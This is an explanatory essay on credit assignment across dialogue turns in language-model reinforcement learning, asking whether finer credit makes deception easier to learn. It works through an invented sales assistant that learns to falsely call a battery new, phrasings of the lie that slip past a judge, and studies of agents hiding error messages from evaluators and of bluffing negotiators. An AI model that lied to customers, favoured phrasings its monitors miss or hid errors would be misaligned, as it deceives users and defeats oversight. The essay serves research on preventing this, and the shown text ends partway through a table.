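# Credit assignment across dialogue turns in language-model reinforcement learning, and whether it helps models learn deception

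## How a score at the end of a conversation reaches its early turns

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a later reward, and how strongly to reinforce it. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) identify the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward as a key source of difficulty in the field in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

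Suppose a shop trains a language model to sell refurbished laptops. A customer asks how old the battery is, the model answers, and after two more exchanges the customer buys or leaves. The shop scores only that outcome. If the model falsely said the battery was new, and this helped produce the sale, an algorithm that maximises sales should make the false statement more likely. Whether it does so in practice, and how fast, depends on how the algorithm assigns credit from the final score to a sentence several messages earlier.

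Developers want better credit assignment so that models learn to ask useful questions early and follow plans whose benefits come later. But the same methods assign credit to honest and dishonest moves in the same way, so better credit assignment might also make deception easier to learn. No experiment appears to have varied only the credit method and measured this kind of deception, so the answer has to come partly from mathematics and partly from experiments that each address part of the question.

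### A conversation as a series of decisions

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction with language models, describe a dialogue as a process in which the model reads the history, replies, and then faces a new user message that depends on the reply. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the conversation so far (the prefix) is the state $s_t$, the model's next message is the action $a_t$, and the user's reply is the transition to a new state. A turn here means one complete message by the model together with the reply that follows it. A whole conversation is a trajectory $\tau$, and its probability is a product:

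$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The factor $\rho$ is the chance of this opening message from the customer, $\pi$ is the model's chance of replying as it did, and $P$ is the customer's chance of answering as they did. Training changes only $\pi$, but the model can still influence what the customer says next, because different replies lead to different answers. During training the customer is often a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user.

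Treating the conversation so far as the state is a simplification, because the customer's budget and suspicions affect the sale but may not appear in the text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, therefore treats the turn-by-turn setting as partially observable. Two customers who have typed identical words may react in opposite ways to the same claim, and training can only average over them.

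The same transcript can be divided into actions of different sizes. If the laptop conversation has three model messages of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), it can be treated as 300 small actions, three large ones, or a single action that gets a single score. How finely the algorithm divides the reward is a separate choice. Trajectory-level credit gives every token in the conversation the same signal, computed from the final reward, even if each token is treated as a separate action. Turn-level credit gives each turn its own signal, which its tokens share. Token-level credit gives each token its own signal.

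### Reward, value and advantage

The policy, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, is the model treated as a rule for choosing messages, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. For example, when the customer asks about the two-year-old battery, the model might call it new 10 per cent of the time and give its true age 90 per cent of the time.

The reward $r_t$ is the number that arrives after turn $t$. Here it is 0 after the first two turns and 1 after the third if the customer buys. The return is the sum of rewards from a given point onward:

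$$G_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{l}\,r_{t+l}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma=0.9$ per turn, a sale in the third turn counts for 0.81 of its full value at the first. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that language-model training usually sets $\gamma=1$, so delay doesn't reduce the reward. When $\gamma$ is below 1, its effect depends heavily on whether a step is a turn or a token. With $\gamma=0.99$ per token, a sale that comes 250 tokens after a claim counts for only about 0.08. Schulman and colleagues (2015) give the rule of thumb that a discount effectively drops any influence delayed well beyond $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps for $\gamma=0.99$.

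Three expected returns do most of the work from here on:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t=s]$$
$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a]$$
$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

The value $V$ of a prefix is the expected return if the model continues with its current policy. The Q-value is the expected return if the model first sends a particular message and then continues with that policy. The advantage $A$ is the Q-value minus the value. Suppose that future rewards are not discounted, and that 80 per cent of customers who hear "new" end up buying, compared with 40 per cent of those who hear the truth. The two Q-values are then 0.8 and 0.4. The model says "new" with probability 0.1, so the value of the prefix is $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.4=0.44$. The false answer has an advantage of $+0.36$, and the true answer has an advantage of $-0.04$.

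The true answer has a slightly negative advantage because a message's advantage is its expected score minus the average for the model's current behaviour. If training raises the share of false answers to half, that average rises to 0.6 and the true answer's advantage falls to $-0.2$, even though customers react to it as before.

Most setups begin from a capable model and don't want it to wander too far, so they subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy made before reinforcement learning started:

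$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\!\left[\sum_t r_t\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over what the trained model writes, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the reference model calls the battery new 1 per cent of the time and the trained model does so 10 per cent of the time, the logarithm is about 2.3. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for the claim is 0.23, while a sale earns a reward of 1. The penalty discourages anything the reference model would rarely write, whether true or false. Lambert reports that many setups for training reasoning switch it off.

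### From the score to the update

Policy-gradient methods turn these quantities into a change in the model. They sample conversations and then adjust the parameters along

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely. The weight $\Psi_t$ determines how far the parameters move in that direction, and a negative weight reverses the move. In this setting, credit assignment means choosing $\Psi_t$.

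Several ways of crediting a token give the correct update on average. Schulman and colleagues list, among others, the total reward of the trajectory, the reward that follows the action, the Q-value and the advantage. Subtracting a baseline, which can be any number that depends only on the prefix, also leaves the expected update unchanged. So even the crudest method, which gives every token the final score, on average reinforces an early lie that raises sales, because conversations with the lie end in a sale more often than conversations without it. Finer credit, if accurate, keeps the same average update but reduces the noise, so training needs fewer conversations before the lie's contribution stands out.

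The simplest estimate of the return, the Monte Carlo estimate, is the score the conversation actually receives when played to its end. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. The customer may have bought because of the price, or left because the bus arrived, but the answer about the battery is credited or blamed anyway. The noise grows with the length of the conversation, because each further turn adds influences on the outcome that are unrelated to the first turn. Using a loose scaling argument, Zhang estimates that with a yes-or-no reward and 100 turns, the signal per action is roughly a hundred times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task.

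Temporal-difference learning avoids waiting for the end. It trains a critic, a model that estimates values, and looks at how the estimate changes from one step to the next:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If the customer replies "good, that was my main worry" and the critic's estimate goes from 0.44 to 0.8, then $\delta_1=0.36$ with $\gamma=1$. The false claim gets credit immediately, two turns before the customer pays. But if the critic's estimates don't respond to what the customer now believes about the battery, $\delta_1$ is near zero and the claim gets almost no credit, however many sales it causes. As the 2015 paper points out, a biased estimate like this does more harm than a noisy one because more samples won't remove the bias.

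Generalized advantage estimation, which the same paper analyses, mixes the two approaches:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the estimate covers only the next step and relies on the critic's value for everything after it. At $\lambda=1$ the middle terms cancel, leaving the discounted return minus $V(s_t)$, a Monte Carlo estimate with a baseline. Intermediate settings, from about 0.9 to 0.99, usually worked best in the paper's experiments on simulated pole balancing and walking. Those settings need care in dialogue, because their effect depends on whether a step is a token or a turn. If $\lambda=0.95$, there is no discount, and the critic's estimate changes only at the sale, 250 tokens after the claim, then the claim gets about three millionths of the credit when steps are tokens. When steps are turns and the sale comes two turns after the claim, the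 claim gets $0.95^2$, or about 90 per cent.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the standard algorithms that use such advantages. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on the same batch of samples without wrecking the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. PPO maximises

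$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\!\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the action has become 1.2 times as likely as it was. With a negative advantage, it stops rising once the action is 0.8 times as likely. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and can reverse the change. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same objective without clipping or a penalty averaged $-0.39$. Clipping also limits how quickly a rare behaviour can become common. If the token that decides whether the model lies starts at a probability of 1 per cent, it would need roughly 22 batches, each multiplying its probability by 1.2, to pass 50 per cent, so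 the lie has to keep being rewarded in batch after batch.

In language models PPO's critic is a further copy of the model that predicts a value at every token, and so PPO gives token-level credit. *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), objects to the memory and computation this takes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) also points out that when only the last token receives a reward, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at all the others. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, 64 in the paper's mathematics runs, and compares them with each other:

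$$\hat A_{i}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives this one number. The paper also has a variant that rewards each reasoning step, but the outcome-only form is the usual one. If the same method were applied to eight conversations with the same opening, three of which end in a sale, every model token in those three would get a weight of about $+1.3$ and every model token in the other five about $-0.8$. Within each conversation, the tokens of the false claim about the battery would get the same weight as those of the polite goodbye.

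### What training on single responses leaves out

Much of the training that made chat models useful doesn't involve assigning credit across turns, because each episode ends after one message. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lambert describes it, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the model writes one completion, a reward model trained on human preferences scores it, and the completion has no influence on the next prompt. The prompt may contain a long earlier conversation, but it serves only as context, and the training doesn't consider what the new message will lead to.

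A clarifying question does badly under this arrangement. "What will you use the laptop for?" contains no information about laptops, so it can look weaker than a confident recommendation. Its value comes from the user's answer. Li and colleagues distinguish static evaluation, where the transcript is fixed beforehand, from interactive tasks, where a question may reveal constraints that the model would otherwise never have learned. The question can be rewarded for that information only in interactive tasks. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) tested a remedy on question answering by training models on preferences that span two turns. These models did better than models trained on the usual single-turn labels and could learn when asking was worthwhile.

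Preference training on the separate steps of a longer task has a similar limit. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises using direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, to choose between snippets one step at a time. This training favours the snippet that reads better at that step and cannot trace a later failure to an earlier decision. The paper is about research agents with search tools, but the point carries over to dialogue. The limit applies when raters compare single steps, because raters who compared whole conversations would also see the later consequences.

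A misleading message, like a clarifying question, can bring a benefit in later turns, which training on single responses doesn't take into account. Such training can still reward a lie that sounds good to whoever scores it, but it can't reward a lie such as "the battery is new" because a sale followed two turns later. However, a rater, or a reward model trained on raters' judgments, may guess where a message is heading and score it for that, so the immediate reward would partly reflect the expected later turns.

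### Deceptive setup moves

A deceptive setup move is an early turn that creates or protects a false belief, or the trust that a later falsehood needs, and that raises reward only through later turns. Calling the old battery new creates a false belief, and changing the subject when the customer asks for the inspection report protects one. A setup move can also be entirely truthful, since honest advice against an overpriced case can build the trust that makes a later lie about the battery believable. A lie in the last message that closes the sale is not a setup move, because its reward is immediate.

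The 2015 paper on advantage estimation has a quantity that makes the delay exact. The response function

$$\chi(l;s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t,a_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t]$$

gives the effect of an action on the reward $l$ steps later, and its discounted sum over all $l$ is the advantage. For a deceptive setup move $\chi$ is zero or negative at $l=0$ and positive somewhere later. A good clarifying question has the same profile. What separates them is the false belief in the customer's head, and that appears nowhere in the formula.

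Training teaches such a move only if the reward pays for it, the model sometimes tries it, and the training signal reaches it.

Whether the reward favors lying depends on the simulated customer and the scorer. Lying raises the score if the customer believes everything, but may not if the customer asks for the inspection report. Suppose the score also covers what happens after the sale, half of the misled buyers return the laptop, and each return scores $-1$. The Q-value of the lie then drops from 0.8 to 0, below the 0.4 for the truth, and its advantage turns negative. In that case, better credit assignment would help the model learn to stop lying earlier in training.

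The model also has to produce the move during training, since a policy gradient can reinforce only what is sampled. GRPO further requires outcomes to differ within a group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that if all the sampled answers succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and only the drift penalty contributes to the gradient. A claim that the model makes in 1 per cent of conversations appears at least once in about 8 per cent of groups of eight and about 47 per cent of groups of 64. PPO can add a bonus for varied output to encourage exploration, while the drift penalty tends to keep rare moves rare. Moves in two parts are even harder to reinforce. If trust-building raises the score only when combined with a later lie, it gains no advantage from that lie under a policy that never tells it, because $Q^\pi$ is the expected return if the model keeps acting as it does now. If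 each part occurs independently in one conversation in a hundred, both occur in one in ten thousand.

A later reward reaches an early move when it enters the weight on that turn's tokens and is not lost in the noise there. Training on single responses leaves the later reward out of that weight entirely. A per-token discount can shrink its contribution to almost nothing, and so can a low $\lambda$ with a critic whose estimates react late. Whole-conversation credit includes the later reward but adds a lot of noise. Of the three conditions, this is the only one that the choice of credit method affects directly. Accurate credit also somewhat reduces the number of samples needed, because the model can learn from a few occurrences of a rare move where a noisier method would need many.

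## One false early claim, calculated under each kind of credit

An invented sales assistant has five-turn conversations, each earning a reward of 1 if it ends in a sale and 0 otherwise. The probabilities are also made up, and lying helps this assistant less than it helped the earlier laptop shop. At turn 1, a customer asks about the battery. With probability 0.9 the assistant answers honestly, and half of those conversations end in a sale. With probability 0.1 it falsely calls the battery new, and 60 per cent of those conversations end in a sale. The value of the opening prefix is $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.6=0.51$, so the advantage is $+0.09$ for the false claim and $-0.01$ for the honest answer.

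The customer believes the false claim with probability 0.8 and then buys with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2, the customer doubts the claim and then buys with probability 0.2. The overall probability of buying after the claim is therefore $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.2=0.6$.

### The same average with different amounts of noise

Suppose first that the claim's tokens get credit equal to the final outcome minus the opening value. This credit is $+0.49$ after a sale and $-0.51$ otherwise, so over many false claims it averages $0.6\times0.49-0.4\times0.51=+0.09$.

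Suppose an accurate turn-level critic supplies the credit, and training uses only the change in its estimate over one turn. If the customer believes the claim, the estimate rises from 0.51 to 0.7 and the claim gets $+0.19$. If the customer doubts it, the estimate falls to 0.2 and the claim gets $-0.31$. The average is again $0.8\times0.19-0.2\times0.31=+0.09$. The averages match because both signals have the Q-value as their mean before the baseline is subtracted. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) gives this as the condition for a correct average update.

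The two signals differ in how much they scatter around that average:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{outcome}}=0.6\times0.4=0.24$$
$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{one step}}=0.8\times0.2\times(0.7-0.2)^2=0.04$$

The missing 0.20 comes from everything that happens after the customer's reaction, such as a quarrel over the price at turn 4. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that this scatter, measured with the prefix and the action held fixed, causes the extra variance in the policy gradient. The remaining 0.04 arises because the customer sometimes believes the claim and sometimes doesn't. *Mean Actor Critic* (2017) points out that a one-step change in value is only a sample of the advantage, and that computing the Q-value and subtracting the value avoids this noise too. In the shop example, this method would give the claim $+0.09$ every time.

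One way to measure the difference is to count the false claims needed before their average credit is two standard errors above zero. The standard error after $n$ claims is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/n}$, so an average credit of 0.09 requires $n=4\,\mathrm{Var}/0.09^2$ claims. One conversation in ten contains the claim, so this takes $10n$ conversations.

| Credit given to the claim | Average | Variance | Claims needed | Conversations |
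|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome minus opening value | +0.09 | 0.24 | 119 | about 1,200 |
| Accurate turn critic, $\lambda=0.95$ per turn | +0.09 | 0.20 | 97 | about 970 |
| Accurate turn critic, $\lambda=0.8$ per turn | +0.09 | 0.11 | 57 | about 560 |
| Accurate turn critic, one step ($\lambda=0$) | +0.09 | 0.04 | 20 | about 200 |
| Exact Q-value minus value | +0.09 | 0 | 1 | about 10 |

The two middle rows assume that the uncertainty left after the customer's reaction resolves evenly over the remaining four turns. Comparing conversations within a large group, as GRPO does, needs about as many claims as the first row, because dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.5 doubles both the average credit, to $+0.18$, and the noise.

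Two standard errors is only a yardstick, and training doesn't wait for it. If a single parameter controls the log-odds of lying, the expected gradient per conversation is

$$p(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{false}}-Q_{\text{honest}})=0.1\times0.9\times0.1=0.009$$

where $p$ is the current probability of the false claim. This holds for every row of the table. The assistant drifts towards lying under all of them, and with noisier credit it wanders more on the way, so it needs smaller steps or larger batches. What is optimal depends on the two Q-values. How fast the assistant gets there depends on the credit method, and also on $p$.

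$p$ can have a much larger effect than the credit method. Suppose the assistant makes the false claim in only one conversation in 1,000. The advantage is then just under 0.1, and the yardstick gives about 96 claims with the final outcome and 16 with the one-step critic, or roughly 96,000 and 16,000 conversations. The critic still reduces the number of conversations by a factor of six, but the expected gradient is 90 times smaller than before under either method. There is also a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 conversations contain no false claim.

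### Where the critic's estimates come from

These figures overstate how well the critic does in practice, because they assume it already has the right values, 0.7 and 0.2. A real critic has to learn them from the same final outcomes. In *TPPO*, a paper on critics for mathematical reasoning, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that every prefix of a response gets the same target, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The critic can distinguish a promising prefix from a hopeless one only by averaging over many responses.

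A critic trained only on the conversations it is scoring would save nothing. Its estimate for each branch, believed or doubted, would be that branch's sale rate in those conversations. Averaging the one-step credits over all the claims would then give the overall sale rate minus 0.51, the same result as using the final outcomes without a critic. The saving has to come from other data, either older batches or similar conversations.

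Suppose honest answers reassure 60 per cent of customers and leave 40 per cent doubtful, and that reassured customers still buy at a rate of 0.7 and doubtful ones at 0.2. The sale rate after an honest answer is then still 0.5. A critic can learn from honest conversations alone how often each group buys. When the assistant first tries the false claim, which reassures 80 per cent, the critic immediately gives it the right credit on average, without needing to distinguish it from the truth. If real critics transfer what they have learned in this way, training on honest persuasion makes a later lie easier to reinforce. No one seems to have measured whether this happens.

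If the critic's estimates respond to neither the claim nor the customer's reaction, one-step credit misses the lie, as in the laptop example, and also misses good early questions.

The estimates may also follow the customer's mood but miss something that matters later. Suppose many customers who believed the lie see the inspection report before paying, so that they buy with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7. Lying now leads to a sale in $0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.2=36$ per cent of cases, well below the 50 per cent for honesty. A critic that doesn't distinguish customers reassured by the lie from those reassured by the honest answer gives both the same average estimate, which is about 0.66 when one conversation in ten contains the lie. One-step credit then gives the false claim about $+0.08$, when its true advantage is about $-0.13$. As the lie becomes more common, the estimate for reassured customers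 falls towards 0.4, but it stays above the 0.2 for doubtful ones, so the claim keeps getting more credit than the honest answer. Training would continue until the assistant always lied, reducing its sales from 50 to 36 per cent.

So a bad critic can teach a lie that the reward doesn't favour, as well as hide one that it does. Credit that includes the final outcome would correct both errors, at the price of more noise. (ArCHer, a method that combines a turn-level critic with token-level training, comes with a theorem about how critic errors affect the result.)

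Wang and colleagues tested how accurate real critics are on mathematics problems. They stopped each response at nine points, ran 128 continuations from each, and took the share that reached the right answer as the true value at that point. From one point to the next, the standard PPO critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the true value 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last, which is no better than chance. In one response, the model wrongly concluded that an equation had a single solution, and the true chance of success dropped by 0.992 while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

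Wang and colleagues propose a critic that adds up a small contribution from each token, on a log-odds scale, instead of estimating every prefix afresh. With the same model generating the responses, it got the direction right 52.7 per cent of the time, against 50.7 per cent for a standard critic with the same loss. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the new critic, its average score on mathematics tests was 8.4 points higher than with ordinary PPO, so modest improvements in a critic may matter a good deal. However, both critics were judged on neighbouring points within the same mathematical argument, and a customer's "I don't believe you" is probably easier to interpret than a subtle slip in algebra.

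There is some evidence that critics react to text from outside the model. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 2,048 runs of a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 per cent of the variation in the critic's estimates within a run. This doesn't show that the estimates move in the right direction, though. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that token-level critics struggle with such tasks because most steps add one token to the prefix, while some add a whole block of outside text, and the critic drifts towards an average over these very different transitions. Its method estimates one value per turn instead.

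Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this makes early tokens look better than they are, and that the model then writes shorter and shorter answers. They first trained the critic to convergence on responses from a fixed model, and they also changed the trace weight, $\lambda$. Together, these changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. If a shop did the same with an assistant that lies once in 1,000 conversations, the critic's initial training would include almost no lies, so its estimates for them would depend on what carries over from honest conversations.

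Training a critic on transcripts written by people adds another difficulty, which Zhang illustrates with an example. Human sellers lie only to customers who look gullible, the transcript doesn't record how anyone looks, and every recorded conversation ends in a sale. These records are consistent with lying raising the chance of a sale by one half on average, and also with lying lowering it by one half. No method can distinguish the two cases using only the text, the action and the outcome. An assistant that samples its own replies doesn't have this problem, because whether it lies can't depend on something absent from its prefix.

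### A trace weight counted in tokens or in turns

The table counted $\lambda$ per turn, but much of the software for training language models counts it per token. In the laptop shop this already made the difference between most of the credit and almost none, and a longer conversation widens the gap. If 400 tokens or four turns separate the claim from the sale, and the critic's estimate again doesn't move until the customer pays, the claim's share of the final surprise with $\lambda=0.95$ and no discount is

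$$0.95^{400}\approx 1.2\times10^{-9}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.95^{4}\approx 0.81$$

The first figure is about one part in 800 million. The average credit still has the right sign, but the update to the claim's tokens is so small that all the other updates would overwhelm it.

According to Yuan and colleagues, a common default for $\lambda$ is 0.95 per token, inherited from simulated robots and video games. They say it leaves early tokens with little credit and also shrinks the final reward in the critic's training targets, so the critic may never learn what early prefixes are worth. They instead set $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and keep 0.95 for the model's own advantages. *VAPO* (2025), a later training recipe for long reasoning, also uses separate values for the two.

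How much credit the false claim gets depends on when the critic's estimate rises. If it rises as soon as the assistant writes that the battery is new, the claim gets full credit. If it rises only when the customer replies, 60 tokens later, the claim gets $0.95^{60}$, or about 5 per cent, of that credit.

Methods for multi-turn agents now often count turns and tokens separately. *VAGEN* (2025) has one discount and one trace weight for turns and another pair for tokens. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets both the discount and the trace weight to 0.95 per turn and 1 per token on household, shopping, puzzle and science tasks. With these settings, a claim made four turns before an unexpected sale would keep $(0.95\times0.95)^4$, or 66 per cent, of the credit. Ren and colleagues use a trace weight of 0.80 per turn, which leaves 41 per cent.

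Counting in turns seems to help ordinary performance. The simplest version tested by Ren and colleagues, which gives every token in a turn the same credit, solved 41.8 per cent of the questions on a web-research benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 40.9 per cent for token-level PPO. The full method, which also adjusts the credit of individual tokens, reached 48.1 per cent. Trace weights of 0.60 and 0.85 both did slightly worse than 0.80, although each setting had only one training run. These tasks don't reward lying, but developers have a commercial reason to adopt settings under which a claim at turn 1 keeps most of its credit at turn 5.

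### When the claim stops paying

With accurate credit, every method so far eventually produces an assistant that always lies. A different outcome requires changing the Q-values or the objective.

A discount can do this. Suppose the false claim costs 0.02 at once, perhaps because some scorer marks the answer down for vagueness, and raises the expected reward by 0.1 four turns later. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per turn, the claim pays only if

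$$-0.02+0.1\,\gamma^4>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>0.2^{1/4}\approx0.67$$

The discount of 0.95 that Chen and colleagues use is far above this, and the claim would still gain about 0.06. If the discount applies per token and the delay is 400 tokens, the break-even point is about 0.996, so even a discount of 0.99 makes the claim unprofitable. Unlike the trace weight, which with an accurate critic affects only the noise, the discount alters what the training is trying to maximise. It's also indiscriminate, because a clarifying question with the same cost and the same later gain stops paying at the same point. (MONA, another training method, goes further and drops later rewards from an earlier turn's objective.)

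The penalty for drifting from the reference model also changes the optimal policy. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and only the first turn can change, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of lying by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, an assistant that started out lying in 10 per cent of conversations should end up lying in about 23 per cent, and one that started at 0.1 per cent should reach about 0.27 per cent. Better credit assignment would get the assistants to these rates sooner but wouldn't raise the rates.

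The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding lies. Suppose a judge reviews each finished conversation, catches the false claim with probability $c$, and gives no reward when it does, even if the customer bought. The expected reward for lying becomes $0.6(1-c)$, while honesty still earns 0.5, so lying is the worse strategy once $c$ exceeds 1/6. If the judge also deducts 1 whenever it catches a lie, the threshold drops to 1/16.

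When the catch rate is above the threshold, precise credit helps the model learn honesty. At a catch rate of one half, the false claim's Q-value is 0.3 and its advantage is $-0.18$. By the same standard as before, it takes about 26 false claims to establish that the advantage is negative from final outcomes, but only two with the accurate one-step critic. A developer with a good judge therefore has reason to want a good critic too.

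An average catch rate can mislead, however. Suppose the assistant has two equally common ways of phrasing the lie, and the judge catches one 30 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. The average catch rate is 17.5 per cent, just above the one in six at which lying and honesty earn the same, so lying earns slightly less than honesty on average. But the first phrasing earns 0.42 and the second earns 0.57, which is more than honesty. Training would therefore make the second phrasing more common and the first rarer, and more precise credit would speed up this change.

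### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far the judge has either caught the lie or missed it, but the people who give feedback often can't check and have to guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback. An evaluator compares pairs of episodes but observes only part of each, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the episode with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns how good each episode looks to the evaluator, and favours the policy whose episodes look best on average.

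The paper distinguishes two ways in which such a policy can go wrong compared with an optimal one. It shows deceptive inflation if, on average, it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the optimal policy does, and so looks better. It shows overjustification if, on average, it makes the evaluator underestimate its results less than the optimal policy does, but performs worse as a result. For example, a student might spend a whole supervision meeting proving that last week's work got done. By the main theorem, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to one that is optimal but doesn't look it.

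In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator reads the log. When the log contains no message about a component, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is too unlikely, the policy that looks best to it is to hide errors. In small simulations, the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to installing normally at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

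The invented shop has a similar threshold. Suppose a reviewer reads the transcripts but can't inspect the battery, and values an honest sale at 1 and a sale based on a lie at 0. If the reviewer thinks there is a probability $q$ that a seller who says the battery is new is lying, they value a sale after that statement at $1-q$. The false claim then appears to be worth $0.6(1-q)$, against 0.5 for the honest answer, so it looks better whenever $q$ is below one in six, even though its true value is 0. A more suspicious reviewer would avoid this mistake but would penalise sellers whose batteries really are new. Those sellers would then have reason to spend several turns on proof, which is how overjustification can arise.

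This calculation extends the theorem's idea to a case outside its assumptions. Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator observes depends only on the state of the world, not directly on the agent's actions, and explicitly exclude systems that tell people how things went. They also assume observations without randomness, unlimited comparison data and an evaluator who follows the stated choice rule, which they concede is unrealistic for people. The theorem doesn't apply to a perfectly rational evaluator who knows exactly which policy produced the episodes, because appearances then match reality on average.

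The theorem is about which policies are optimal, so it has no term for credit assignment. A better critic would only make training reach the deceptive policy sooner. Skipping the separate reward model doesn't help either, because the analysis also covers direct preference optimization. One possible remedy is to account for the evaluator's limited view during learning. This led to the truly optimal policy in three of four small test cases where standard training had failed, though one of those three successes was luck, according to the paper. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to determine what the evaluator wanted, and the assistant kept hiding its errors.

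## Deception learned from one reward per conversation

In the invented shop, the assistant learned a profitable lie even with the crudest credit assignment, once it had told the lie often enough. Two experiments with real models, from 2017 and 2024, come close to testing this. In both, every message in a conversation received much the same credit for the overall result, nobody instructed the models to deceive, and the researchers found deception after training. It is less clear how much of that deception could affect the reward only through a later turn.

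### A game of books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to bargain in English. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide them. Each player has private point values for the items, which total 10 across the whole set. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. They exchange messages until one of them signals a deal, and each then enters the agreed division separately. Both score 0 if their entries differ or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

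A player who wants only the hats has a reason to hide it. If they seem to want the books too, they can give up the books later and ask for the hats in return. (Later researchers used the same game to measure deception and to train against it.)

The researchers first collected 5,808 negotiations between paid crowd workers, averaging 6.6 messages of 7.6 words each. They then trained a network to predict the dialogues word by word, given one player's values. The network wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily.

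Next, the network was trained with reinforcement learning by negotiating with a fixed copy of itself, which served as the user simulator. When the researchers let both copies learn, the language drifted away from English. To keep the learner close to human usage, they also followed every four reinforcement updates with one update on the human dialogues. The run used 4,086 simulated conversations.

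At the end of each conversation, every token that the learner had written received the credit

$$R_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu),\qquad \gamma=0.95$$

Here $r$ is the learner's final score, $\mu$ is the running average of its earlier scores, and $T-t$ is the number of tokens left before the end. There is no critic, and the credit a message gets does not depend on what that message achieved. This is trajectory-level credit with a per-token discount, so the last messages get the most credit and the opening gets the least.

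### Planning ahead while playing

Lewis and colleagues also gave the negotiators a way to plan. Before each message, the network drafts ten candidates. It simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each candidate, writing both players' parts, and sends the one with the highest average score. These simulations, called rollouts, estimate the Q-value of each candidate, which is a much finer measure of credit than the one used in training, but they don't change the network's parameters.

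The table gives average scores out of 10, with the negotiator's score first and its partner's second. A failed negotiation counts as 0.

| Negotiator | Against the imitation-trained network | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
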